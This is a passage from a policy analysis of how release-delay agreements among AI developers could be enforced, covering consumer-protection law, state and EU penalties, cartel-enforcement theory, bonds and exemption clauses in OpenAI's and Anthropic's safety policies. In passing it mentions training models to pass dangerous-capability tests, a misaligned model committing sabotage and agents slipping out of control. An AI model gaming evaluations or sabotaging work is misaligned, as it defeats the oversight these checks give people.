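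If AI developers jointly asked Nvidia to stop selling chips to a defector, their boycott would be worryingly similar to the Guild's. They could argue that the defector accepted this sanction when it signed the agreement, but that argument might fail. The Guild lost its case even though about 12,000 shops had signed agreements to cooperate with its boycott, more than half of them only because they feared losing their supplies. The developers also could not use this argument if they boycotted a firm that had never signed.

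### A broken promise as deception

The FTC Act, which the US Federal Trade Commission enforces, forbids businesses to deceive consumers. A company that publicly promised to hold a model until March and then released it in January might break this law. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that mattered to their choices. That would be hard to show, since most people do not choose a chatbot because its maker promised to delay the next one. The law would not cover a promise in a private contract between rivals if consumers never saw it.

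A company could also argue that it was sincere when it made the promise and later changed its mind. This argument would be stronger if the company announced the change before releasing the model.

The FTC usually responds to deception with an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company from doing it again. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this law, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to recover customers' money. A company that violates the order can face heavy penalties. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A penalty that arrives after seven years is too late to help with a 60-day breach, but a developer already under such an order would have good reason to be careful about its next promise.

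In October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands also cover some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Those materials could let investigators compare what the companies promised with what they did. Such demands are a step in an investigation and do not mean the FTC has accused either company of anything.

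Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law that month. States can therefore act when the FTC does not. This matters because the FTC's chairman also sits on the White House AI task force, which Engadget thinks is more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

### State penalties

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. None of them sets a waiting period or a release date.

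| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can sue for it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general | In stages from January 2027 |

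Legal penalties can still apply to release timing indirectly. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into that framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking it.

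The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same provision. Illinois can also penalize a company for not following its own framework, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, though Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the framework duties. A rival that kept its own promise cannot sue for these penalties and can only complain to the attorney general, who may not act. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to any announced penalty under SB 53.

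A company can also rewrite its framework. California and New York both give it 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could try to drop a waiting period, release the model the next day and publish the change a month later. The wording of both laws would allow the attorney general to argue that the published version still applied when the model was released.

Illinois makes a secret breach easier to find. Large developers must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither of the other states requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But an annual audit could come many months after a two-month breach.

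From January 2027, New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a power to block releases, but the statement only lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and it lasts two years if nothing changes. A company that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

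The maximum penalties used to be higher. Lawmakers cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York also lowered its maximums, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither law specifies whether 60 days of forbidden use would count as one violation or 60. If a New York court counted each day separately, the maximum would be $178 million, but it could just as easily count the whole episode as one violation, with a maximum of $1 million.

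### What an EU fine costs in days of turnover

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how the Commission will use it. The Commission can impose the fine for breaking the Act's rules, which require makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act does not require developers to wait a fixed time before releasing a model, and breaking a promise to a rival does not in itself violate it.

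Even the maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is small next to the possible gain. It equals about eleven days of turnover. For a developer with an annual turnover of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, the maximum fine would be $1.095 billion, and a single $1 million penalty from California would equal about 14 minutes of turnover.

Suppose the developer releases a model 30 days early, and this raises its sales by 60%, the same proportion as in the earlier example. The extra sales bring in $60 million a day, which covers the maximum fine in a little over 18 days. The table compares the fine with an order that takes the model off the market ten days after release and keeps it off until the agreed date.

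| Sanction | Extra sales | Fine | Left over, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, model stays on sale | $1.8 billion | $1.095 billion | $705 million |
| Release blocked after ten days | $600 million | None | $600 million |
| Both | $600 million | $1.095 billion | A loss of $495 million |

These figures depend on the developer's costs. If it spent half of the extra revenue on computing power and other expenses, a month's lead would earn it $900 million, and the maximum fine would be enough to deter it. But the Commission bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, so if sales have doubled since then, the maximum fine equals only five and a half days of current turnover. The Commission also has to keep fines proportionate, so it might not impose the maximum.

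The fine and the blocking order work best together. The order limits how much the developer can earn from the breach, so a fixed fine is more likely to exceed those earnings. The order also keeps a dangerous model away from most users, which a fine imposed after release cannot do.

### Orders that block a release

An order is of little use unless it comes quickly. Regulators can act fast enough to interrupt a service. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy almost immediately. It restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes. The temporary American export ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also stopped a developer from supplying customers, though neither government was enforcing a promise to delay a release.

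On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a broader temporary order that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The order would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed in June after a shooting at Florida State University.

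The court would have to decide who counts as independent and what they must approve. An order not to release a named model before a set date would be much simpler to write and enforce.

An order from this court might also apply only in Florida. The state is relying on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* points out that an injunction under that law is "effective throughout the state". OpenAI does not need to train its models in Florida, so an order limited to the state would mainly affect what it could sell there.

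The case has also moved slowly. OpenAI tried to transfer it to federal court, but a judge there sent it back. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, describes the request for an order but mentions no ruling. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the case has not kept its new models off the market.

Uthmeier said that Altman could join the request if he was sincere about wanting limits. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, and joining could have turned a pause it controlled into one that a judge could enforce, but only OpenAI would have been bound. The company replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry. That is a reasonable objection from a firm worried about losing its place, though it was also a convenient reason not to join the request.

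Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. If the Commission is investigating a serious risk and the developer offers measures to reduce it, the Commission can make those measures legally binding. A promise to delay a release might count as such a measure if the delay gave the developer time to address the risk. The Commission could in principle accept matching promises from several developers, but only if it had grounds to act against each of them.

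Even a fast court order comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights. If the developer broke the agreement by using the model internally, a court can order it to stop, but would need an embedded evaluator to confirm that it had obeyed.

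## When the penalty falls on the firms that complied

A fine or a court order can single out the firm that broke its promise. Reversion cannot, because all the members stop waiting together. Firms that kept an agreement can end up paying for someone else's breach, or for their own honesty, in four ways:

- Reversion lowers every member's earnings, including those of the members that waited.
- A firm that punishes another often has to spend money, give up sales or slow its own work to do it.
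- A firm that reports a dangerous test result may have to pause its model, while a firm that hides one carries on.
- A penalty for breaking a promise does not reach a firm that never made one.

### What reversion costs four members

Using the invented payoffs from the earlier section on penalties, suppose four developers each earn 10 a month while they all wait. One releases early, the others find out, and all four go back to racing, which cuts each firm's earnings to 6. Together they lose 16 a month, and the three that kept the agreement bear 12 of that. With ten members, the compliant firms would bear nine tenths of the loss.

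The defector may bear even less than its equal share, because it already has a new model on sale while the others may need weeks to get theirs ready.

In the earlier example, four months of racing were enough to deter a breach that took two months to detect. Over those four months, the three compliant members lose a total of 48 to make the defector lose 16.

The public suffers as well. Suppose that each month in which one firm sells a poorly checked model causes 3 units of expected harm to people outside the industry. The original two-month breach causes 6 units. If all four firms then race for four months, they cause another 48.

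Most of the economic theory about such punishments comes from price-fixing cartels, where a breakdown is good for the public because prices fall. A breakdown in a safety agreement may bring customers better models sooner, but it also brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. The designer of a release-timing agreement therefore has to consider the effects of a breakdown on outsiders, which an economist advising a cartel can ignore.

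### Price wars without a cheat

Reversion can also begin when every member has kept the agreement. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed why firms might accept this. In its model, cartel members agree to restrict output. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce. Demand also varies randomly, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less.

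The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they enter a price war, in which each firm produces whatever is most profitable for itself for a fixed period, and then they return to the restricted output. A firm that secretly produced more would earn more that month, but it would also push the price down and make a price war more likely. If the members set the trigger and the length of the war correctly, the added risk cancels the gain and nobody cheats.

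Price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls without any cheating. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, since cheating would have been unprofitable for all of them. They have to start a price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if low prices went unpunished.

An auditor that sometimes accuses honest firms creates the same problem. Green and Porter's formula, written in the notation of the earlier example, gives the value of membership to an honest firm as

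p/(1 − δ) + (c − p)/[1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F].

The first term is what the firm would earn by racing forever. The second is the extra it earns from the agreement. F is the monthly chance of a false alarm, and each alarm leads to T − 1 months of racing.

With c = 10, p = 6, δ = 0.95 and four months of racing after an alarm, membership is worth 200 if there are no false alarms, and the agreement contributes 80 of that. If an auditor checks four members every month and wrongly flags each honest one 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is about 19%. Membership is then worth 168, so false alarms remove about 40% of the agreement's contribution.

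False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because a cheat has less to lose. If the auditor catches 95% of breaches within the month, the expected loss from one month's cheating falls from 13.4 to 6.6, barely more than the 6 a firm gains by it. If the auditor wrongly flagged 7% of honest firms instead of 5%, the expected loss would be 5.3, less than the gain. The members could restore the deterrent by racing for six months after each alarm, but honest firms would then face longer punishments as well as more frequent ones, and membership would be worth only 155.

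The firms in Green and Porter's model sell identical products and can change only how much they produce, so they cannot punish one suspect without punishing the rest. AI developers can penalize a single suspect through a fine or a bond. The model also fits secret use of an AI system inside a company much better than it fits public release.

### The railway and bromine cartels

The best-known evidence for this theory comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, examined weekly prices and quantities from 1880 to 1886 and rejected the idea that shifts in demand and cost alone explained them. The railways seemed to switch between cooperating and competing. By Porter's estimate, they cooperated in 246 of the 328 weeks. Going by press reports from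 the time, the figure was 203.

That finding shows that there were price wars, but not whether cheating started them. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's explanation. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, later traced the breakdowns to unexpected movements in New York grain prices. Neither study found that one railway's unusual share of the traffic had set off the wars, as it might have if that railway had been undercutting the rest. But several railways could have given small secret discounts at once without changing their shares much.

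Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, is more doubtful, and counts these railways among the industries where firms really did cheat in secret. Levenstein studied the internal records of a cartel of bromine producers, who fought six price wars between 1885 and 1914. Only two came mainly from trouble monitoring the agreement. Levenstein describes these two, which lasted 12 and 6 weeks, as short and mild, but by the article's own figures the price fell 43% during the second, so "mild" seems to suit only the first.

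Bargaining was the main cause of the other four. Some began when a firm openly broke the agreement to get better terms. The longest lasted 201 weeks, and the price fell by 57%. An AI developer could do the same by releasing a model early and offering to wait again once the others had changed the rules in its favour. Better monitoring would not prevent this, because the firm wants everyone to know it has broken the agreement.

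The bromine producers kept the threat of price wars but gradually used them less. They collected more information about one another and found other punishments. This is only one cartel, and its members were selling a chemical rather than racing to improve one, but they had three decades to learn that enforcing their agreement through price wars was expensive.

### Why the members will want to forgive

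Once a breach is over, the compliant firms have a good reason to overlook it. In the four-firm example, each can earn 10 a month if they keep waiting or 6 if they carry out their threat to race. The defector can apologise, promise to behave and correctly point out that everyone would be better off without a race. But the threat won't deter a firm that knows beforehand that the others will overlook a breach.

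When carrying out a threat would hurt the firm that made it, theorists usually make the threat believable by adding a second one. A review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) explains that a firm carries out the punishment because the others would otherwise punish it for failing to. This works in theory, but if all the firms can meet and agree to overlook the breach, no firm will carry out the second threat. AI developers could easily hold such a meeting, particularly if they all belong to the same standards body.

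Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied which agreements survive the temptation to forgive a violator. Roughly, a punishment is renegotiation-proof if at least one firm always prefers carrying it out to returning at once to cooperation, and so will refuse to forgive. They found that in many games this requirement strictly limits how much cooperation the players can sustain.

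A suitable punishment does exist in the two-firm dilemma at the start. Each firm gets 3 when both wait and 1 when both release, while a firm that releases alone gets 5 and the one that waits gets 0. If A cheats, it must wait in the next round while B releases, and afterwards both wait again. B gets 5 in that round and would get only 3 by forgiving A, so it has no reason to renegotiate.

A also has a reason to accept its punishment. If it refuses, it gets 1 point that round and still faces the same penalty in the next. Cheating earns A 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, while keeping the agreement earns it 3 in each. The threat therefore deters A as long as a point next round is worth at least two thirds of a point now.

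In a real agreement, the members could punish the defector by making it hold its next model for an extra 60 days while they released theirs on the normal dates. They would gain customers without anyone releasing an unchecked model, and the public would not face a race.

An extra wait works as a penalty only if the defector agrees to serve it. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, withdrew instead. An extra wait needs to be backed by a penalty that the defector cannot escape by leaving, such as forfeiting money it has already deposited.

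The economist Scott Barrett applied the same reasoning to environmental treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). If one country breaks a pollution-reduction treaty, the others can punish it by polluting more, but they suffer too. The more countries there are, the more this harms those that complied, so they may never carry out a threat severe enough to deter anyone. Barrett concluded that such treaties tend to have few members or, if they have many, to require little of them.

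A long list of signatories to an agreement among AI developers is a reason for suspicion, because a threat by six firms to race if one defects may be less believable than the same threat from two.

### When punishing slows the punisher

A member that sues the defector pays the legal fees, and a cloud company that cuts the defector off loses a customer, but every member benefits from the stronger deterrent. Suppose a lawsuit costs 9 and is worth 5 to each of three compliant members. The three would gain 6 overall, but a member that paid for the lawsuit alone would lose 4, so each waits for another to sue.

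In the AI race model of Han and colleagues, careful teams lose 1 unit of payoff per round to precautions and move at speed 1, while careless teams move at speed 1.5. A promise to be careful counts only if both teams make it. Each team follows one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Promises to be careful? | What the team then does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Careful if the other team also promised, careless otherwise; punishes a team that breaks its promise |
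| Free rider | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| Cheat | Yes | Always careless |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always careless |
| Independent careful team | No | Always careful |

Punishment lowers a cheat's speed by 1, to 0.5. In one version it also lowers the punisher's speed by 0.3, to 0.7. If these speeds lasted for a whole race of 100 steps, the punisher would need about 143 rounds and the cheat 200, so the punisher would still win. In another version the punisher also loses 1, which stops it completely, while the cheat continues at 0.5 and wins.

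The results depend on the risk that carelessness ends in disaster. At low risk, open risk-takers dominate. At intermediate risk, the race is a dilemma, and punishers dominate in the lower part of that range. At higher risk, most teams are careful without promising anything. Some cheats survive when punishment harms the punisher as much as the cheat.

Nobody punishes a team that takes risks after openly refusing to promise, because it broke no promise. When Han and colleagues removed the option to refuse, harsh punishment that did little harm to the punisher suppressed risk-taking even where the risk was low and speed benefited both teams.

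An outside institution can also punish cheats, so that no team has to slow itself down to do so. The results were similar. When the institution reduced a cheat's speed by only 0.5, making it as fast as a careful team, the promises were less effective in the intermediate range.

This is an argument for letting a release-timing agreement's shared auditor impose penalties and paying its costs from a common fund, so that no member has to volunteer to punish another. But the institution in the model punishes at no cost to anyone and always recognises a broken promise, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

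In the model, a disaster destroys only the careless team's own winnings and does not harm the public. When Han and colleagues find that carelessness is better for everyone at low risk, "everyone" means the two teams. Counting harm to other people would shrink the range in which carelessness is better.

The model also has only two teams in each race. When one team refuses to promise, a punisher protects itself by being careless too. With six developers, the same rule would lead all of them to be careless if one refused. Han and colleagues leave promises among larger groups to future work.

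### Penalising the defector alone

The table compares four responses to a two-month breach by one of four members. It ignores discounting and counts one firm racing for one month as one firm-month.

| Response | Defector loses | Three compliant members together | Further racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent reversion | 4 every month | Lose 12 every month | 4 firm-months every month |
| Four months of reversion | 16 | Lose 48 | 16 firm-months |
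| Fine of 13 paid to an outsider | 13 | Lose nothing | None |
| Bond of 13 shared among the compliant members | 13 | Gain 13 | None |

A fine or bond is clearly better on these figures, because the members can deter the breach without racing. It fails if the defector expects to gain far more than it can forfeit, for instance by taking a decisive lead in AI research. It also fails if the defector pays and carries on. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer could break a pausing agreement and pay damages, and they suggest tying penalties to revenue to make this too expensive. Charging for each further day of breach would have a similar effect.

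If the defector still won't stop, the others cannot be expected to wait forever, so some threat of reversion probably has to remain. The members can make reversion much less costly by limiting how long it lasts. At δ = 0.95, permanent reversion costs the three compliant members 240 in today's money, while four months of it costs them about 45.

The firms need to agree beforehand how long they will stop waiting after a defection and how they will return to the agreement, since they would otherwise argue about both during a race. The defector might have to stop using the disputed model, give the auditor its logs and deposit a new bond. The others would then resume waiting on an agreed date. They could not take back the models they had released in the meantime, so some of the risk to the public would be permanent even after a short race.

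### Who should receive a forfeited bond

Paying the forfeited bond to the compliant members compensates them and gives them a reason not to forgive the violation, but it also gives them a reason to accuse an innocent rival.

Suppose each of four members has deposited a $500 million bond, and the agreement divides a forfeited bond equally among the other three, about $167 million each. One member thinks that if it spends $5 million on lawyers and experts, it has a 5% chance of convincing the auditor of a false accusation. The expected payment is $8.3 million, so the accusation yields an average profit of $3.3 million. If the forfeited bond went to an unconnected third party instead, the accuser would lose the $5 million.

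Dividing the money by a fixed formula does not solve this, because the members still have some influence over the ruling. They make the accusations and supply part of the evidence.

Paying the bond to a third party removes the reward for both false and true accusations. A firm might still make a false accusation to damage a competitor, and an honest member could spend $5 million exposing a real breach and get nothing back. The agreement could therefore pay a successful accuser $6 million from the bond and give the rest to the third party. On average, a member with a 90% chance of proving its case would come out slightly ahead, while the false accuser would still lose $4.7 million.

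The third party must not be the auditor, because the auditor would then profit from finding firms guilty. A charity that one member funds or controls would also be a poor choice. A public research fund with no ties to any member would be better.

If the compliant members no longer receive the money, they may want to waive the penalty to preserve good relations. The agreement can prevent this by giving the fund a legal right to the bond as soon as the auditor certifies a breach. The fund gains nothing from good relations among AI developers, so it has no reason to waive the penalty.

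To reduce the risk that an American court treats this payment as a penalty, the members could first use the bond to repay losses that a compliant firm can prove. But larger payments to members would restore more of the motive for false accusations.

### When honesty triggers a pause

In Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities has to stop work on it. They argue that this gives developers a good incentive to spend more on safety, since doing so helps them avoid pauses. A developer can also avoid pauses by testing less thoroughly or by training the model to pass the test. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test questions secret and using long evaluations with human participants, which are harder to prepare for.

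Secret tests do not help if the developer finds the danger itself. Suppose reporting it leads to a three-month pause that costs the developer 4 a month, or 12 in total. If the developer hides the danger and the auditor discovers it, the developer has to pause and also pay a fine. Reporting is cheaper than hiding only if the fine is large enough.

| Chance that the auditor finds a hidden result | Fine needed if the reporter bears the whole cost | Fine needed if the members refund half |
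|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 0 |
| 20% | 48 | 18 |
| 10% | 108 | 48 |

A refund therefore matters a great deal when detection is poor. It should be money paid from a common fund, because a shorter pause would reward the developer for admitting that its model was dangerous by letting that model return to use sooner. The developer should also bear part of the cost, so that it cannot profit by inventing dangers.

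Pausing every similar model also protects the reporter, since its rivals cannot take its customers while it waits. But Alaga and Schuett worry that a developer in the lead might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. They think whistleblower protection would make this riskier, because several teams would probably have to take part in the deception. An auditor could also repeat the test before anyone else had to stop.

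A developer that confesses to breaking the agreement needs different treatment from one that reports a dangerous model. Under US competition policy, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it can escape criminal prosecution. A release-timing agreement could likewise reduce the fine for a firm that reports its own breach before the auditor finds it.

The reduced fine for confessing still has to remove the profit from the breach. In the earlier example, a two-month breach requires a fine of 13. Suppose a firm pays 13 if it confesses and 40 if it stays silent and the auditor catches it, which happens half the time. Staying silent then costs 20 on average, so the firm does better to confess, and it gains nothing from cheating. An American court might object to the 40 as a penalty, but the members could hold the money as a bond.

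Even if an agreement gives a developer credit for reporting a problem, the state is not bound by it. In his complaint against OpenAI, California's attorney general used what the company had told him about losing control of its agents. He had already served a subpoena, so the disclosure was hardly voluntary. Even so, when an engineer proposes telling the other members about a problem, a developer's lawyers may cite the case as a reason not to.

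### Firms that promised nothing

Contract penalties apply only to members, and laws against deception apply only to companies that have said something misleading. A developer can avoid both by making no promise, or by making one so vague that nobody can prove a breach. A precise promise is more useful to everyone else, but it exposes the company that makes it to more legal risk. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into its California safety framework, for example, it would risk a state penalty that a competitor with no wait in its framework would not face.

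In the running example, a firm that releases while the others wait earns 16 a month, against 10 for a member. An outsider can earn that 16 openly for as long as the members keep waiting. To make joining worthwhile, somebody has to impose a cost of more than 6 a month on the outsider or give members benefits worth as much. Shared safety research and a certificate that large customers demand would help, but they seem unlikely to be worth 60% of a member's normal earnings.

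The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, penalized countries that had not joined by restricting trade with them in the harmful chemicals. Barrett considered this central to the treaty's success. The restrictions made joining more attractive as membership grew, and they let members punish outsiders without damaging the ozone layer.

Governments could do something similar for AI by buying only from developers that observe the waiting period, or by requiring every developer that sells in their market to observe it. Private companies can do much less, because a joint refusal to deal with an outsider may be an illegal boycott. Penalizing outsiders also takes away the freedom to refuse that Han and colleagues wanted to protect. That is a small loss if the danger is real, but a small developer whose models pose little risk would have a fair complaint. A capability threshold like the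 one Hassabis proposed would exempt that developer.

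## Exemptions and escape clauses

Like small developers, hospitals and governments can have fair reasons to ask for different treatment. A hospital may need an urgent repair to a model it already uses, and a government may want to test a new model before the public gets it. An exemption leaves a firm, a model or an activity outside the waiting period from the start, while an escape clause lets a member suspend its obligation to wait in stated circumstances. Both are useful to honest members, but a dishonest member can also use them to present a breach as legitimate.

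### Safety research during the wait

Researchers have to use a new model to study it, so banning all use during the wait would defeat much of the wait's purpose. Anthropic's 14-day trial therefore exempts safety work, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies.

Even an honest engineer would struggle to draw that line. OpenAI now monitors its most capable training runs token by token, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Suppose a developer with a similar monitor asks its new model to halve the computing power the monitor uses. The project improves a safety system, so it seems to qualify. It also frees 10 units of computing power for every 100 that training itself uses, and the developer can use them to build a stronger model.

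Successful safety research has made models more useful before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Amodei helped develop it at OpenAI, partly as a safety technique. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A company could have done this training during a waiting period and truthfully called it alignment work.

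A narrower exemption would restrict what a company does with the results, so nobody would have to judge its motives. During the wait, staff could test the new model and use it for safety projects they had filed with the auditor beforehand. They could not use any code, data or findings from those projects to develop a more capable model until the wait ended. The developer in the example could build its cheaper monitor at once, but would have to keep using the old one on its training runs for the remaining days. Engineers would still remember what they had learned, so the agreement should also cap the computing power exempt projects may use.

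An evaluator would need logs showing where the results of each job went. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and other problems.

### Urgent repairs and emergencies

Suppose that on day 10 of a 60-day wait to release a new model, someone finds a way to make the developer's existing model reveal customers' passwords. The developer shouldn't have to wait another 50 days to fix the fault. But the easiest fix may be to replace the old model with the new one, so a developer eager to sell the new model could often cite such faults to justify releasing it early.

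The agreement could allow a repair only if the model's scores on named capability tests stay roughly the same, and require the developer to notify the auditor within a day. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, is a partial precedent. It requires a new evaluation of a small update if the update makes a model unexpectedly more capable.

A new model might also help in a pandemic or a large cyberattack. An exemption for any "emergency" would be too loose, because a company about to run out of money could claim one. A public health or cybersecurity agency should therefore declare the emergency. The developer could then give the model early only to responders the agency named, and their access would lapse after two weeks unless the agency renewed it. The release date for everyone else would stay the same.

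### Small developers and open-weight models

Testing and waiting cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Anthropic recommends trying to spare smaller developers when deciding which ones must provide risk analyses. Tech Trenches complains that under Amodei's proposed law, a lab trying to reach the frontier would have the same overhead as Anthropic but a fraction of the money.

However, a large, rich developer can also be behind. If the leaders wait 60 days and it does not, it gains up to 60 days on them with each generation of models. A large member could also move its research to a small affiliate. A capability threshold like the one Hassabis proposed would therefore work better than an exemption for small companies, provided that affiliates counted as part of their parent. A small company that crossed the threshold could get help with testing costs from the members' common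 fund, but it would still have to wait.

The case for exempting open-weight models is strong because defenders can run them without a supplier's permission, as Hugging Face did after it was attacked. But a blanket exemption would let a member publish a model's weights on the first day of the waiting period and sell access to the same model on its own servers. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can make its earlier safety assessment of that model obsolete.

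It would be safer to exempt an open-weight model only if it scores no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities than a model anyone can already download. If the rule said "about as high" instead of "no higher", each release could score slightly higher than the one before.

### Government and defence use

A private agreement cannot override a government's legal right to a model, and public testing bodies need access before release. But defence ministries are also large customers, so a developer could earn a great deal from them while public release is delayed and use their feedback to improve its next model.

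Military use is not necessarily safer than public use. Anthropic's policy mentions government as a setting where a misaligned model might eventually commit sabotage. The agreement could exempt government testing but allow operational use only after a named agency requests it in writing. The agency would run the model on separate systems, and no usage data would go back to the developer's research staff. The agency may refuse to tell the auditor how it uses the model, but the auditor needs to know only when access began and how many people have it.

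### Clauses that apply when a rival moves first

These exemptions all concern a member's own actions, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also written policies that depend on what their competitors do. A timing agreement might well use the same wording, although neither policy is an agreement with a rival.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The clause covers the "High" and "Critical" capability levels. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared.

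The clause covers safeguards, not release dates, but it can still lead to an earlier release. The framework forbids OpenAI from deploying a High model until its safeguards are sufficient, so a lower requirement leaves less work to do before release.

OpenAI decides whether it has met each of these conditions. If the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI can be "more protective" while doing very little. The condition about overall risk also becomes weaker when several companies use it in turn. If five developers each add 4% to the existing risk and decide that the increase is not meaningful, together they raise the risk by about 22%, because each starts from the level the previous developer left.

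A rival's release may influence OpenAI even if the company never invokes the clause, because its internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this separately, though the company promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model.

This wording may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new requirements, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.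 But OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by 4 December, although GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale.

### Anthropic's conditions for delay

Anthropic's policy used to apply regardless of what its competitors did. In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve companies had policies with conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy had both. Version 3, from February 2026, made its main commitments to delay depend on competitors. The table is based on version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

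| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
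| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when a race would be most dangerous. The promises also do not apply when Anthropic lacks good evidence about its rivals, which Anthropic admits in the policy will often be the case. Anthropic says it might pause anyway, and made this clearer in an April revision, but a competitor could not hold it to that.

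The first commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", but a delay uses up that lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to make its model safe, the commitment would end before the work was finished.

Anthropic also controls the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In July the company added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if it was much faster than it would have been without AI. This is reasonable, since AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. But Anthropic was revising the trigger for its own delay, four months before Cotra judged that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold.

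Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on the post says an earlier essay about such commitments had developers delaying "if needed", and thinks it would be strange if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

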